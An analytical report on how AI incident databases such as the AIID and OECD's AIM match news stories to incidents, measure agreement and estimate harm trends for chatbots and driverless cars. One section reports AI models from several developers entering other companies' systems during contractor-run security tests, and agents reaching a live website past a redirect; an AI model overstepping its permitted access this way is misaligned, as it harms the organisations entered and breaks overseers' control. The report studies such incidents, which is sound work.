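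Another rule applies when a product is vulnerable because it uses a function from another product. If there was a safe way to use the function, each product that used it unsafely gets its own number. Otherwise, one number covers them all. By analogy, the invented citations would count as a separate failure at each law firm, because a lawyer can use a chatbot safely by looking up the cases it cites. Every firm needs the same remedy, but each has to adopt it separately because one firm's checks don't protect another firm's clients.

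Only someone who knows how the software works can apply the test. The organisations that assign CVE numbers are often the suppliers, who can inspect their own code. A journalist can report that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, but will rarely know whether one software change would have prevented this incident and an earlier one. Companies have little reason to volunteer the answer, especially during a lawsuit.

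The question is even harder for AI models, because retraining a model may change many of its behaviours at once. Two unrelated errors could disappear together, or one could disappear while another appears. Even for ordinary software, the CVE Program leaves the meaning of "Independently Fixable" partly to the judgment of whoever assigns the number.

### One contractor and several companies' models

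A series of cases from 2026 shows that a shared cause can connect incidents involving different developers' models. The Israeli company Irregular runs security tests on AI models for their developers. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during such a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access, according to a news report quoted in Simon Willison's blog post *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Willison (2026) also noted that Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar cases involving the same contractor.

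Meta's and Google's models are different systems by almost any definition, which is enough to rule out a variant. The AI Incident Database lists Irregular among the deployers in the Meta case and gives the implicated systems as Muse Spark 1.1, a version of Meta's model, and AI agent systems in general. This counts against treating Irregular's test set-up as the shared system, even though the database's definition of a system allows for more than a model.

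The causes only partly overlap. If Irregular had configured its tests correctly, the models would presumably have stayed offline, and that one fix might have protected all the companies they entered. But internet access did not force the models to enter anyone's systems. Each developer would still have to train its own models to stay within their permitted targets.

The October 2026 incident on the Gemini page suggests that the second cause matters too. A different testing firm, Trajectory Labs, was running the agents that tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, so fixing Irregular's set-up would not have stopped them.

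The evidence about the causes is also limited. Meta has an interest in blaming its contractor, and it told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account later. A spokesperson called the model's behaviour similar to the earlier cases, but Fortune reported that the incidents were not identical. "Related incident" fits what is known so far, because the cases share a contractor and probably part of a cause.

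The databases handled the cases in opposite ways. By 10 August, the AI Incident Database had separate records for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (Incident 1627) and Claude Mythos 5 (Incident 1628), and for Meta's case (Incident 1649). The two Claude models belong to one family, so an editor who counted models in the same family as the same system would have had to compare the incidents' causes and harms before deciding that one was not a variant of the other.

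The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) is a single AIM record covering OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIM also has two records that appear to concern only Meta's case, the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026). The combined record is useful to someone checking on Irregular, but counting records alone does not show how many models and companies were involved. Searches found no record of Google's case in either database, though one may exist.

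### What would show that a failure came back

The most serious kind of repeat is a failure that returns after a company says it fixed the problem. Showing this requires the date of the fix, the date of the new event, the version of the system in use, and evidence of what went wrong inside it.

Consider a robotaxi company that repairs a fault in recognising sirens on 1 March, in version 8 of its software. In April, a newspaper reports that one of its cars blocked an ambulance. The report could turn out to mean any of the following:

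| What investigators find | What it means |
|---|---|
| The obstruction happened on 20 February | It came before the fix |
| It happened on 10 March, and the car was still running version 7 | The fix had not reached the car |
| It happened on 10 March, and the car was running version 8 and missed the siren | The fix did not fully work |
| It happened on 10 March, and the car was running version 8 but had a faulty map | This is a different failure |
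| It happened on 2 April, and the car was running version 9 and missed a siren that version 8 recognises | A later update brought the fault back |

A reader who knew only that the cars had blocked another ambulance might assume the third explanation in every case, while the company would probably prefer the fourth.

Incidents don't always become public in the order they happened, so their dates can mislead. The Google test took place in May, months before Meta's case was in the news, but Google's breaches became public after Meta's. A reader following the headlines could conclude that Irregular had not learned from the earlier cases. The AIID dates Meta's incident 5 August, the day a spokesperson confirmed it. If Irregular had corrected its set-up in July, that date would make the correction look like a failure, although the test may have come before it.

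AIID editors can record some of this information. Atherton and McGregor count a model update as an incident response, which editors can attach to the original record. Editors can also list the model's version among the implicated systems. But adding a dated note about a later development is always optional, and an older record may have no system tagged. Editors who change such a record for another reason don't have to research the system.

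CVE records come closer to what is needed. The CVE Program requires each record to name at least one product that is or might be affected, and recommends listing the versions in which the supplier has fixed the flaw. With that list, someone who knows which version a company was running can check whether it should have been safe. But when a fix is incomplete, the rules allow the remaining weakness to keep the old number or receive a new one, so two careful organisations could count the same flaw differently.

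The Trajectory Labs case may include a failed fix. According to the AIID's summary, the agents reached Epoch AI's live website again in a later, unapproved test, despite a redirect that should have sent them elsewhere. The AIID records both tests as one incident, so the second does not add to any count. An editor would need to know when somebody set up the redirect, and whether it was a response to the first test, before calling the second test a failure that returned after a fix.

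## How reliably editors, annotators and software make the match

Even with sensible rules for recognising repeats, a database can misfile new reports, because an editor may overlook an old record or software may confuse one crash with another. There is little published evidence on how often this happens, and most of it concerns easier tasks than spotting a repeat.

### Finding the right incident for an article

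Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested software that could help the AIID's editors attach new reports to existing incidents. They took a copy of the database from October 2024 and removed the issues, which left 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The software compares each report's title and text with every incident's title and description, then ranks the incidents by similarity.

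In one example, a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers received treatment, and according to another, 24 went to hospital. The reports are easy to match despite the different numbers because few other incidents are likely to involve bear repellent.

Russo and colleagues trained their models on 75% of the data, validated them on 12.5% and tested them on the remaining 12.5%, or 475 reports. They scored the models on three measures. Suppose a model ranks the incidents for each of four reports, and the right incident comes 1st, 1st, 3rd and 6th.

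- Accuracy@K is the share of reports whose right incident is among the top K. Here Accuracy@3 is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%, and Accuracy@10 is 100%.
- Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR@K, gives each report 1 divided by the position of its right incident, or 0 if that incident is outside the top K, and takes the average. Here MRR@3 is (1 + 1 + ⅓ + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.58. A model that always put the right incident first would score 1.
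- Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG@K, also gives more credit for a higher position, but the credit falls more slowly. A report whose right incident comes 3rd earns ½ instead of ⅓, so NDCG@3 here is (1 + 1 + ½ + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.63. With K at 3, it puts the seven models below in the same order as the other two measures, so the table leaves it out.

The seven models compared were of four kinds. BM25 matches texts by the words they share. A second version of BM25 adds queries generated by the language model T5. Cross-encoders process a report and an incident together and score the pair, while sentence transformers convert each text into an embedding and compare embeddings by cosine similarity.

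| Model | Kind | Accuracy@3 | MRR@3 | Accuracy@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words | 58.4% | 0.526 | 66.6% |
| BM25+T5 | Shared words and generated queries | 70.4% | 0.637 | 79.0% |
| quora-roberta-base | Cross-encoder | 51.3% | 0.400 | 74.1% |
| ms-marco-MiniLM-L4-v2 | Cross-encoder | 66.6% | 0.554 | 83.7% |
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | Sentence transformer | 97.4% | 0.948 | 98.8% |
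| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Sentence transformer | 98.0% | 0.955 | 98.9% |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1 | Sentence transformer | 98.2% | 0.963 | 99.0% |

The best model put the right incident in the top three for about 466 of the 475 reports. Its two scores imply that it ranked the right incident first for roughly 450, or 95%. The three sentence transformers scored too close together to rank, but all did far better than the other four models.

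The best model did much worse when it had only a report's title and not its text, with an Accuracy@3 of 77.2%. Some headlines barely identify the event. One report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1145*, about lawyers fined over a court filing with invented citations, has the headline "A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning", which could describe hundreds of cases. The length of the text mattered much less. Accuracy@3 was 98.9% for reports shorter than the median and 97.3% for the rest.

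Russo and colleagues also trained the best model on five increasingly large sets of reports. Accuracy@3 was 92.1% with 571 reports, fell to 88.3% with 1,713 and reached 95.3% with 2,855, although they describe the improvement as consistent. Accuracy@10 was 97.5% with both the smallest and largest sets. The largest set seems to be all the training data, yet the model scored 95.3% here and 98.2% in the main test, and they do not explain the difference.

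### What the ranking test leaves out

Every test report matched an incident already in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new event. A working database also receives reports of events that nobody has filed, and the same software would produce a ranked list of old incidents for those too.

The software would need a cutoff to declare an event new. For example, it could treat any report whose best match scores below 0.8 as a new incident. A high cutoff creates duplicates, and a low one merges separate events. Sometimes no cutoff avoids both errors. In the earlier example with invented numbers, two accounts of the same Tesla crash scored lower than accounts of two different crashes, so any cutoff low enough to join the two accounts would also join the two crashes.

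Russo and colleagues misleadingly call their 475 test items "variants". An AIID variant is a separate event, but the test items are reports that editors had linked to incidents, and most are presumably further accounts of the same event. The paper defines the AIID term correctly elsewhere, so this is probably a slip, but a hurried reader could conclude that software recognises repeated harms 98% of the time, which nobody tested. A model that learns to ignore the difference between 24 and 54 workers might also ignore whether an accident happened in March or May.

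The 98% may be too high even as a measure of how often the model finds the right incident. The researchers split the data into training and test sets by report, and do not mention keeping each incident's reports in the same set. Incidents average between four and five reports, so the model had probably trained on other articles about many of the test incidents. It would not have that advantage when matching the second article about a new event.

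The descriptions may also have helped the software. AIID editors write an incident's description from its reports, so the software was probably matching some test reports with text based on those same reports. This is almost certain for incidents with only one report, and when that report first arrived, the database had no incident to match it with.

The test also treats the editors' links as correct. Two of the six reports filed under the Dutch benefits scandal are about a different algorithm in Rotterdam, but software that kept them separate would be marked wrong. The study therefore measures how well software reproduces the editors' decisions, including any mistakes.

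Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses only the text and may miss causes and system features that a report does not state. An editor needs these facts to identify a variant. They suggest adding structured data about the incidents, making the matches easier to explain, and using large language models to find deeper links between reports. They also suggest trying the software in editors' work, where a ranked list could save time even if a person still had to decide whether any suggestion was right.

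### The AIID's own suggestions

In 2022, when the AIID held about 1,600 reports, it had a tool for matching new reports to existing incidents. Broce and colleagues, then students at Oregon State University, built it with Longformer, a language model designed for long documents. The tool computes an embedding from roughly the first 2,000 words of a new report and compares it with the average embedding of each incident's reports.

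The tool was tested by removing a report from its incident and checking whether the tool could match the two again. It succeeded about 94% of the time. If that figure refers to the top suggestion, it is close to the 95% that Russo and colleagues' best model achieved on a larger database. In this test too, every report had a correct incident to be matched with.

The tool did worse with short texts. Broce and colleagues also suspected that incidents with few reports got lower scores, though they wanted more research on this. If they were right, the tool could match the second article about an obscure accident with a famous accident instead.

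Editors used the tool in 2022 to check whether a submission was already in the database, and the AIID's submission form showed similar incidents to anyone who pasted in enough text. Incident pages now have a panel of similar incidents too. As of August 2026, the panel on incident 1145, the case of the invented citations, listed these three:

| Suggested incident | Date | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation via AutoComplete | April 2011 | 27 |
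| Northpointe Risk Models | May 2016 | 15 |
| COMPAS Algorithm Reportedly Performs Poorly in Crime Recidivism Prediction | May 2016 | 21 |

All three suggestions have some connection with the law, but none is about a lawyer citing cases that do not exist. Atherton and McGregor include AI-generated legal errors among the AIID's recurring types of incident, so the database should contain much closer matches. All three also have many reports, which fits the bias Broce and colleagues suspected, but one page is far too little evidence to confirm it.

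Visitors can use a link in the panel to flag unrelated incidents. The page does not list any matches confirmed by an editor, give the number of flags, or explain what happens after a visitor flags an incident. A suggestion there is therefore only the output of a text-comparison program and does not establish that an incident is a repeat.

Atherton and McGregor are wary of similarity scores in another part of the database, where a tool flags two entries for a company or product as possible duplicates because their names are alike, as with "Gemini" and "Google Gemini". They tell editors to treat the score "as triage only", because similar names may belong to a company and its subsidiary, and editors cannot easily undo a merge. They also warn about automation bias, the habit of trusting a tool's output without checking the source. An editor who sees three plausible incidents beside a new article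 might attach the article to one of them even though it describes a new event.

What counts as a good match also depends on what the match is for. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes software that warns companies about past incidents relevant to their own use of AI. The software compares summaries of what each system was for, because Kornilova and colleagues consider matching by product or vendor name the least reliable approach. A company using one coding assistant could then learn that a rival assistant had produced unlicensed code. The warning is useful, but if the company's own assistant later did the same, it would be a mistake to record that incident as a variant of the first, because the two products are different systems. The paper gives no accuracy figures.

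### How far people agree

Matching depends on people as well as software, and people can disagree even when they follow the same written rule. Atherton and McGregor give no figure for how often two AIID editors would file the same article the same way.

CSET was in a better position to measure agreement, because two annotators coded each incident independently. The AI Incident Database describes this procedure on its page for annotator 1 but does not report how often the two agreed. Its *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page has the same fields for another annotator, so anyone with both sets of records could compare them where they overlap, though it is unclear how many incidents both annotators coded.

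The result might overstate how often the annotators agreed, because CSET's colleagues reviewed the annotations before publication and may have already corrected some disagreements. A fair calculation would need each annotator's answers from before the review.

It should also allow for agreement by luck. Suppose two annotators each label 10 of 100 incidents as wrongful arrests, and they agree about 90 of the 100. That sounds impressive, but they agree on only 5 of the wrongful arrests. The other 85 agreements are about incidents that neither of them picked. If both had chosen their 10 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 incidents. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

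kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Agreement also tends to fall when an analyst combines fields. If two annotators agree on the sector in 90% of incidents and on the type of harm in 80%, they agree on both in between 70% and 80%. A recurring type defined by five fields could be much less reliable than any single field.

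The MIT AI Incident Tracker published agreement figures for its own categories. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents and followed the same instructions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act and only 0.31 for the severity of harm, even though the measure gave partial credit for ratings that were close but not identical. Ten incidents are too few for precise figures, but the reviewers clearly found severity hard to judge.

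The project then compared eight language models with the answers that the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. On severity, several models matched those answers at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight did worse than chance. After the team clarified its instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five sets of categories. But the team had improved the instructions using the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others. The team plans to set some incidents aside for later checks.

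Each model also classified every incident three times. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. These rates do not apply to AIM, for which the OECD uses a different model, but they weaken the argument that automation treats all stories alike. AIM can process the same story twice in the same way and produce different answers.

### A language model beside human assessors

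Mengesha and colleagues ran a comparison closer to the problem of recurring types of incident. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to find AIID incidents that fit a precisely worded question, and asked people to judge a sample of the same incidents without seeing the model's answers. Three people assessed incidents for a question about injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles, and four did so for a question about AI chatbots.

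The assessors and the model decided whether each incident had the right subject, such as an autonomous vehicle, and the right event, such as an injury. They could answer true, false or indeterminate for each. An incident was a full match only if both answers were true. The table gives the average kappa for pairs of assessors.

| Decision | Model and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
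| Vehicles: event | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Vehicles: full match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots: subject | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: event | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Chatbots: full match | 0.81 | 0.68 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. It did noticeably worse on whether a vehicle incident involved the right kind of event. The overall result may be better partly because the full match ignores some disagreements. If the model answers "false" about the event and a person answers "indeterminate", they disagree on that question, but neither has found a full match.

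Mengesha and colleagues call the comparison a "sanity check" and say it has negligible statistical power. Each question had three or four assessors, so one unusual assessor could change the averages. One assessor agreed perfectly with the model about chatbots, which made the researchers suspect that the model's answers had leaked. They ran only one model, and only once. For a stronger test, they recommend at least a second run, a second model and five assessors per question.

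Even a much larger version would test only whether software can recognise an incident of a given type. Two articles about one injury would both correctly match the question about vehicles, so an analyst would still have to find out whether they describe the same crash.

### When mistakes cancel out

A database's total number of events is a poor measure of how well it matches stories to events. Suppose 100 stories arrive in a year, 60 about events already on file and 40 about new events, one each. If the software files 10% of the first group as new events and wrongly merges 10% of the second group with existing ones, the database adds 42 events instead of 40, even though 10 stories were misfiled.

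| Stories | Correct number of new incidents | Number the database adds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 about events on file | 0 | 6 |
| 40 about new events | 40 | 36 |
| **Total** | **40** | **42** |

The total is only 5% too high, but 10 of the 100 stories are in the wrong place. The database has six duplicates and is missing four real events. Those four may well matter most to someone looking for repeats, because a second failure of the same system usually resembles the first more than other events do.

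The errors nearly cancel only because of the mix of stories. If 80 stories the following year are about events on file and 20 are about new events, the same error rates produce 8 duplicates and lose 2 events. The database adds 26 incidents instead of 20, which is 30% too many. The number of new events has halved, but the number of incidents added has fallen by only 38%.

### A test that could settle the matter

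A fair comparison of the AIID's editors, AIM and other software would test them all on the same set of labelled story pairs. Some pairs would describe the same event, some an event and its repeat, and some unrelated events. Several people should label each pair independently, using written definitions and without seeing how any database had filed the stories. Where they cannot agree, the set should record the disagreement, because it would be unfair to mark software wrong on a pair that experts disagree about.

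The test set needs plenty of difficult pairs, such as two crashes by the same model of car, or a report of an accident and a verdict on it seven years later. The AIID's 1,600 or so incidents form about 1.3 million pairs, and nearly all of them are unrelated, so a program that answered "unrelated" every time would get an excellent score on a random sample.

The test set also needs to be fairly large. If software wrongly merges 10% of repeats with the original event, testers would need about 400 independent pairs of a repeat and its original to estimate that rate to within three percentage points. They should report wrong merges and missed matches separately, because a combined error rate could hide a high rate of either one. Part of the set should stay private, or developers could tune their software to it.

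Difficult pairs would show where a method fails but exaggerate how often it fails in ordinary use. The testers should therefore also take a few weeks of incoming stories, in the order they arrived, and show each editor or program only the incidents already on file. Some of those stories would match no earlier incident, so this would test how well editors and programs recognize a new incident.

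## What counts of repeated harms can and cannot show

Even if a database filed every story under the right event, a growing number of repeats would not prove that a system had become more dangerous. More people may be using it, or journalists may be more interested in its failures. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw incident count combines how much people use AI, how often that use does harm, and how likely somebody is to notice and report the harm. Duplicate records also inflate the count.

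### Four numbers behind one count

One can write a count of records as a product:

count = exposure × harmful events per unit of exposure × share of events recorded × records per recorded event

Exposure is the amount of use or contact in which a harm could occur. The example below applies the formula to invented figures for a robotaxi fleet that sometimes blocks ambulances.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
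|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with ambulances | 10,000 | 30,000 | × 3 |
| Obstructions per 100 encounters | 1 | 1 | None |
| Share of obstructions recorded | 20% | 40% | × 2 |
| Records per recorded obstruction | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |
| **Records in the database** | **40** | **360** | **× 9** |

The count rises ninefold, although an ambulance that meets one of these cars is no more likely to get stuck than before. If the company had halved the risk per encounter, the count would still have grown 4.5-fold. To keep the count at 40, the company would have had to cut the risk to a ninth of what it was.

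Better matching corrects only the last factor, the number of records per recorded obstruction, which falls below 1 when an editor lumps several obstructions into one record. With exactly one record per recorded obstruction, the database would have 20 records in the first year and 120 in the second, which is still a sixfold rise. Editors can't correct the other factors, which depend on the company's business and on the press.

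A count can also fall while a system gets worse. If the risk of an obstruction per encounter doubled but the share of obstructions that journalists recorded fell to a quarter of its earlier level, the same number of encounters would produce half as many records.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues borrow their solution from epidemiology, because epidemiologists also have to work with incomplete reports and populations of uncertain size. An analyst first writes a precise question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods.

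Ideally, both numbers come from an authoritative source, such as a register of crashes. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources or, if that isn't possible either, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases provide only a minimum figure for harm.

The two trends together determine the classification:

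| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

When the evidence does not establish both directions, the result is "Unclassifiable". A "Mitigating" result does not mean that total harm has fallen. If use triples and each use becomes half as dangerous, total harm rises by 50%.

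### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case study concerns conversations in which people in the US turned to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It compared the number of times in 2024 and 2025 that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

Mengesha and colleagues first searched the two databases. Many of the matches were composite narratives, articles that discuss many cases or a general pattern rather than a single event.

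| Records found | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, all full matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID, individual cases only | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIM, all full matches | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| AIM, without composite narratives and duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

Cleaning the data reduced the 77 AIM records from 2025 to three cases. These involved four harms, presumably because one case was a murder-suicide. The cleaning also reduced an almost tenfold rise from 2024 to a threefold one, and a second case from 2024 would have halved that ratio.

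The AIID figures are too small to show a trend under one of the study's own rules. The software that searches the database is supposed to abstain when either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. The researchers nevertheless call the figures from the databases "directionally consistent" with their other estimates.

The cleaning may also have removed real harms. For instance, the seven California lawsuits over ChatGPT appear in two AIM records from November 2025. A total of four harms can't include all seven, so it must omit at least some of them, perhaps because the articles discussed them together. Anyone who wants a complete list of cases would have to extract the individual events from composite narratives.

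### How 12 incidents became 110,025 harms

Some AIID incidents involve many victims, so the software also estimates a range for the number of harms in each one. The total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Nearly all of this increase comes from two composite narratives. One is an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. The other is OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. If these two contributed round numbers, as seems likely from the totals, the other ten incidents account for only about 14 to 25 harms.

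OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thinking should not have added to the harm count. It covers people whom the chatbot could have harmed, and some of them may have received good advice. The lower figure of 10,014 is therefore not a safe minimum, although the study uses such totals as minimums.

### Estimating the conversations that never make the news

Few harmful conversations become news unless somebody is injured or dies. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated their number from published figures on chatbot use. They estimated that about 34 million Americans used chatbots each week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these figures by 0.15%, the share of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*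 (2025). They then estimated how many of these conversations included an undesired response.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | × 0.55 |

On these figures, total harm grew by two-thirds while harm per conversation fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. The paper inverts this division, printing it as 3/1.7, which is about 1.8. The correct division, 1.7/3, gives 0.57, and the less rounded totals give 0.56, so the stated 0.55 is close enough.

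The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- People use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT, and those chatbots respond about as well.
- The 0.15% share, which OpenAI published in October 2025, applies to both years.
- User numbers changed steadily between the dates with published figures.
- The share of undesired responses was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

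The first assumption is risky because ChatGPT's share of users fell during the period, and Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. It also hides differences between users. Many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, and chatbots that play a character are popular with teenagers. These chatbots could have become more dangerous while the average conversation became safer.

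The last assumption matters most. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure cancels most of the uncertainty about user numbers. The apparent improvement comes almost entirely from the drop in that share from 60% to 8%.

Those percentages come from OpenAI's own tests, for which it chose conversations likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also counts any response that falls short of its guidelines as undesired, not only those that encourage self-harm. For both reasons, the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high, so they aren't reliable counts of people harmed by chatbots.

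The trend could still be right if errors in ordinary conversations fell in proportion to errors in the tests. There is some support for this from OpenAI's update to GPT-5. Undesired responses fell by 61% in one test, from 23% to 9%, and the company estimated that they fell by 65% in real use.

Clinicians who compared the older GPT-4o with the updated GPT-5 for OpenAI found only 52% fewer undesired responses, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% means 87% fewer. The clinicians may have judged different conversations, so the two figures need not match. But if undesired responses had fallen by 52% in August 2025 and stayed at that level, harm per conversation in 2025 would have been roughly 0.7 of its 2024 level, a much smaller improvement.

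### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as Mitigating with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. To calculate the weights, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. For example, the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 has a 95% range of 2 to 8 million. They then drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw.

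The 58.6% is the share of the evidence that the method assigns to Mitigating, not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. With the same inputs, the paper's formulas show harm per conversation falling in about 82% of draws and rising in 14%. The method treats the difference, about 69% before rounding, as the share of the evidence it can classify. It divides that share between Mitigating and Escalating in the ratio of 82 to 14 and assigns the rest to Unclassifiable.

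This adjustment is cautious because it keeps a nearly even split from looking like a firm result. But the factors of 2 and 1.5 are the researchers' rough judgments, so the decimal place in 58.6% means little. The weight also does not account for whether the test results describe ordinary conversations.

The incident records have almost no effect on these weights. They could matter only if the recorded minimum came close to the estimated total, and even a minimum of 10,014 is far below 4 million.

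### Driverless cars, where companies report crashes

Exposure is easier to estimate for driverless cars. US regulations require companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on within the 30 seconds before the crash, so the count depends far less on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, even though the number of reports nearly doubled.

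The mileage for 2025 is partly a guess, because only Waymo, the largest operator, had published recent totals. The researchers scaled up Waymo's mileage using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The lower share alone would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the higher share about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the finding of a decline is stronger than the one about chatbots. The study gives Mitigating a weight of 91%.

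Even here, reports may outnumber crashes, because two companies may report the same crash or one company may file again after learning more. If the number of reports per crash stayed the same, these duplicates would raise the rate in both years without changing the trend.

### Two databases, two totals

AIM and the AIID can give very different totals for the same subject. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both in August 2024 for incidents that affected workers and found 600 in AIM and 57 in the AIID, but the two searches differed in almost every respect.

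| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 600 | 57 |
| News reports on those incidents | 6,744 | 533 |
| What the search covered | US incidents from January 2023 to August 2024 | All 721 incidents then in the database |
| How the search identified workers' incidents | AIM's automatic "workers" label | Keywords, then sorting by hand |
| Harms that might happen in future | 35% of the incidents | Excluded |

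Without the possible future harms, AIM's total would be about 390, still almost seven times the AIID's. But the two totals would still cover different kinds of incidents. AIM's label also covers people under pressure to build AI systems. For the AIID, Ledford left out harms outside the workplace, such as errors in unemployment benefits. Ledford also left out deepfakes unless somebody made them as a condition of employment.

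The choice of keywords also affected the result. All six AIID incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned harm to workers, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did. Incidents that matched none of the seven final search terms never reached the sorting stage. Ledford concluded that neither database describes harms to workers well enough to support a comprehensive worker protection policy.

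A larger database can have fewer cases of a particular harm. In the study of self-harm, the AIID had twice as many individual cases for 2025 as AIM, the larger database.

Totals can also conflict within one database. Mengesha and colleagues found six AIID incidents about wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors in 2022 and six in 2024. Though the incident count was the same, the number of arrests described in those incidents rose from 6 to between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, documented two cases in each year. The researchers rightly declined to classify the trend.

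A rise in both databases' counts is weaker evidence of a real increase in repeated harms than it seems. The databases rely on many of the same news outlets, so a burst of press interest could raise both totals at once.

### Which harms reach the record

Before a harm appears in a public database, somebody has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the harm has to fit the database's definition. Mengesha and colleagues point out that biases at these stages multiply.

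Suppose 90% of one kind of harm gets through each of the six stages, compared with 70% of another kind. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database, but only about 12% of the second. The first would look more than four times as common even if both happened equally often.

A shocking answer from an American chatbot is likely to reach the AIID, because anyone can post a screenshot and the company may respond publicly. A credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is much less likely to appear there. Its victims may never learn why they were refused a loan. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. They warn that a lack of records does not show that no incidents occurred.

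Coverage also depends on volunteers. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 AIID incidents with 4,743 reports. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The top submitters were current or former editors. If one of them switched from submitting reports about driverless cars to reports about deepfakes, the mix of incidents in the database could change even if the mix of actual incidents had not. Richards and colleagues describe the database's statistics as "heavily impacted by sampling bias" and use the database mainly to study how companies and the public respond to incidents.

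Investment scams give an idea of how many cases incident databases can miss. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 AIID incidents in 2025 in which scammers used deepfakes to cheat US investors. That year, the FBI received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one AIID incident can cover many victims. But the FBI's number is probably also far too low, since older surveys suggest that only about 5% of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that handles complaints about companies.

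Incomplete coverage distorts a trend less than a total, provided the coverage stays constant. If a database always records 10% of events, the count doubles when events double. If it records 10% one year and 20% the next, a doubling looks like a fourfold rise. Press interest in AI and the number of people submitting reports have changed a great deal, so an analyst who assumes constant coverage has to justify it.

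### Counts that change without a new event

Editors of the AIID can also change a count when tidying its records by merging entities, which are shared records for companies, products and groups of people. The site transfers every incident from the deleted entity to the surviving one, so merging the AIID's two pages for Gemini would change the count on the remaining page.

In an invented example, a database lists 12 incidents under "Northgate Robotics" and 5 under "Northgate Robotics Inc.", with 2 appearing under both names. An editor merges the two pages on 1 April, so the "Northgate Robotics" page shows 12 incidents in March and 15 in May. A newspaper could report a 25% rise in two months, although Northgate's robots hurt nobody in that time.

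In this case, the later total is more accurate, but a mistaken merge would make the total less accurate. If Northgate Robotics were only a customer of a similarly named company, the merged page would attribute one firm's incidents to the other.

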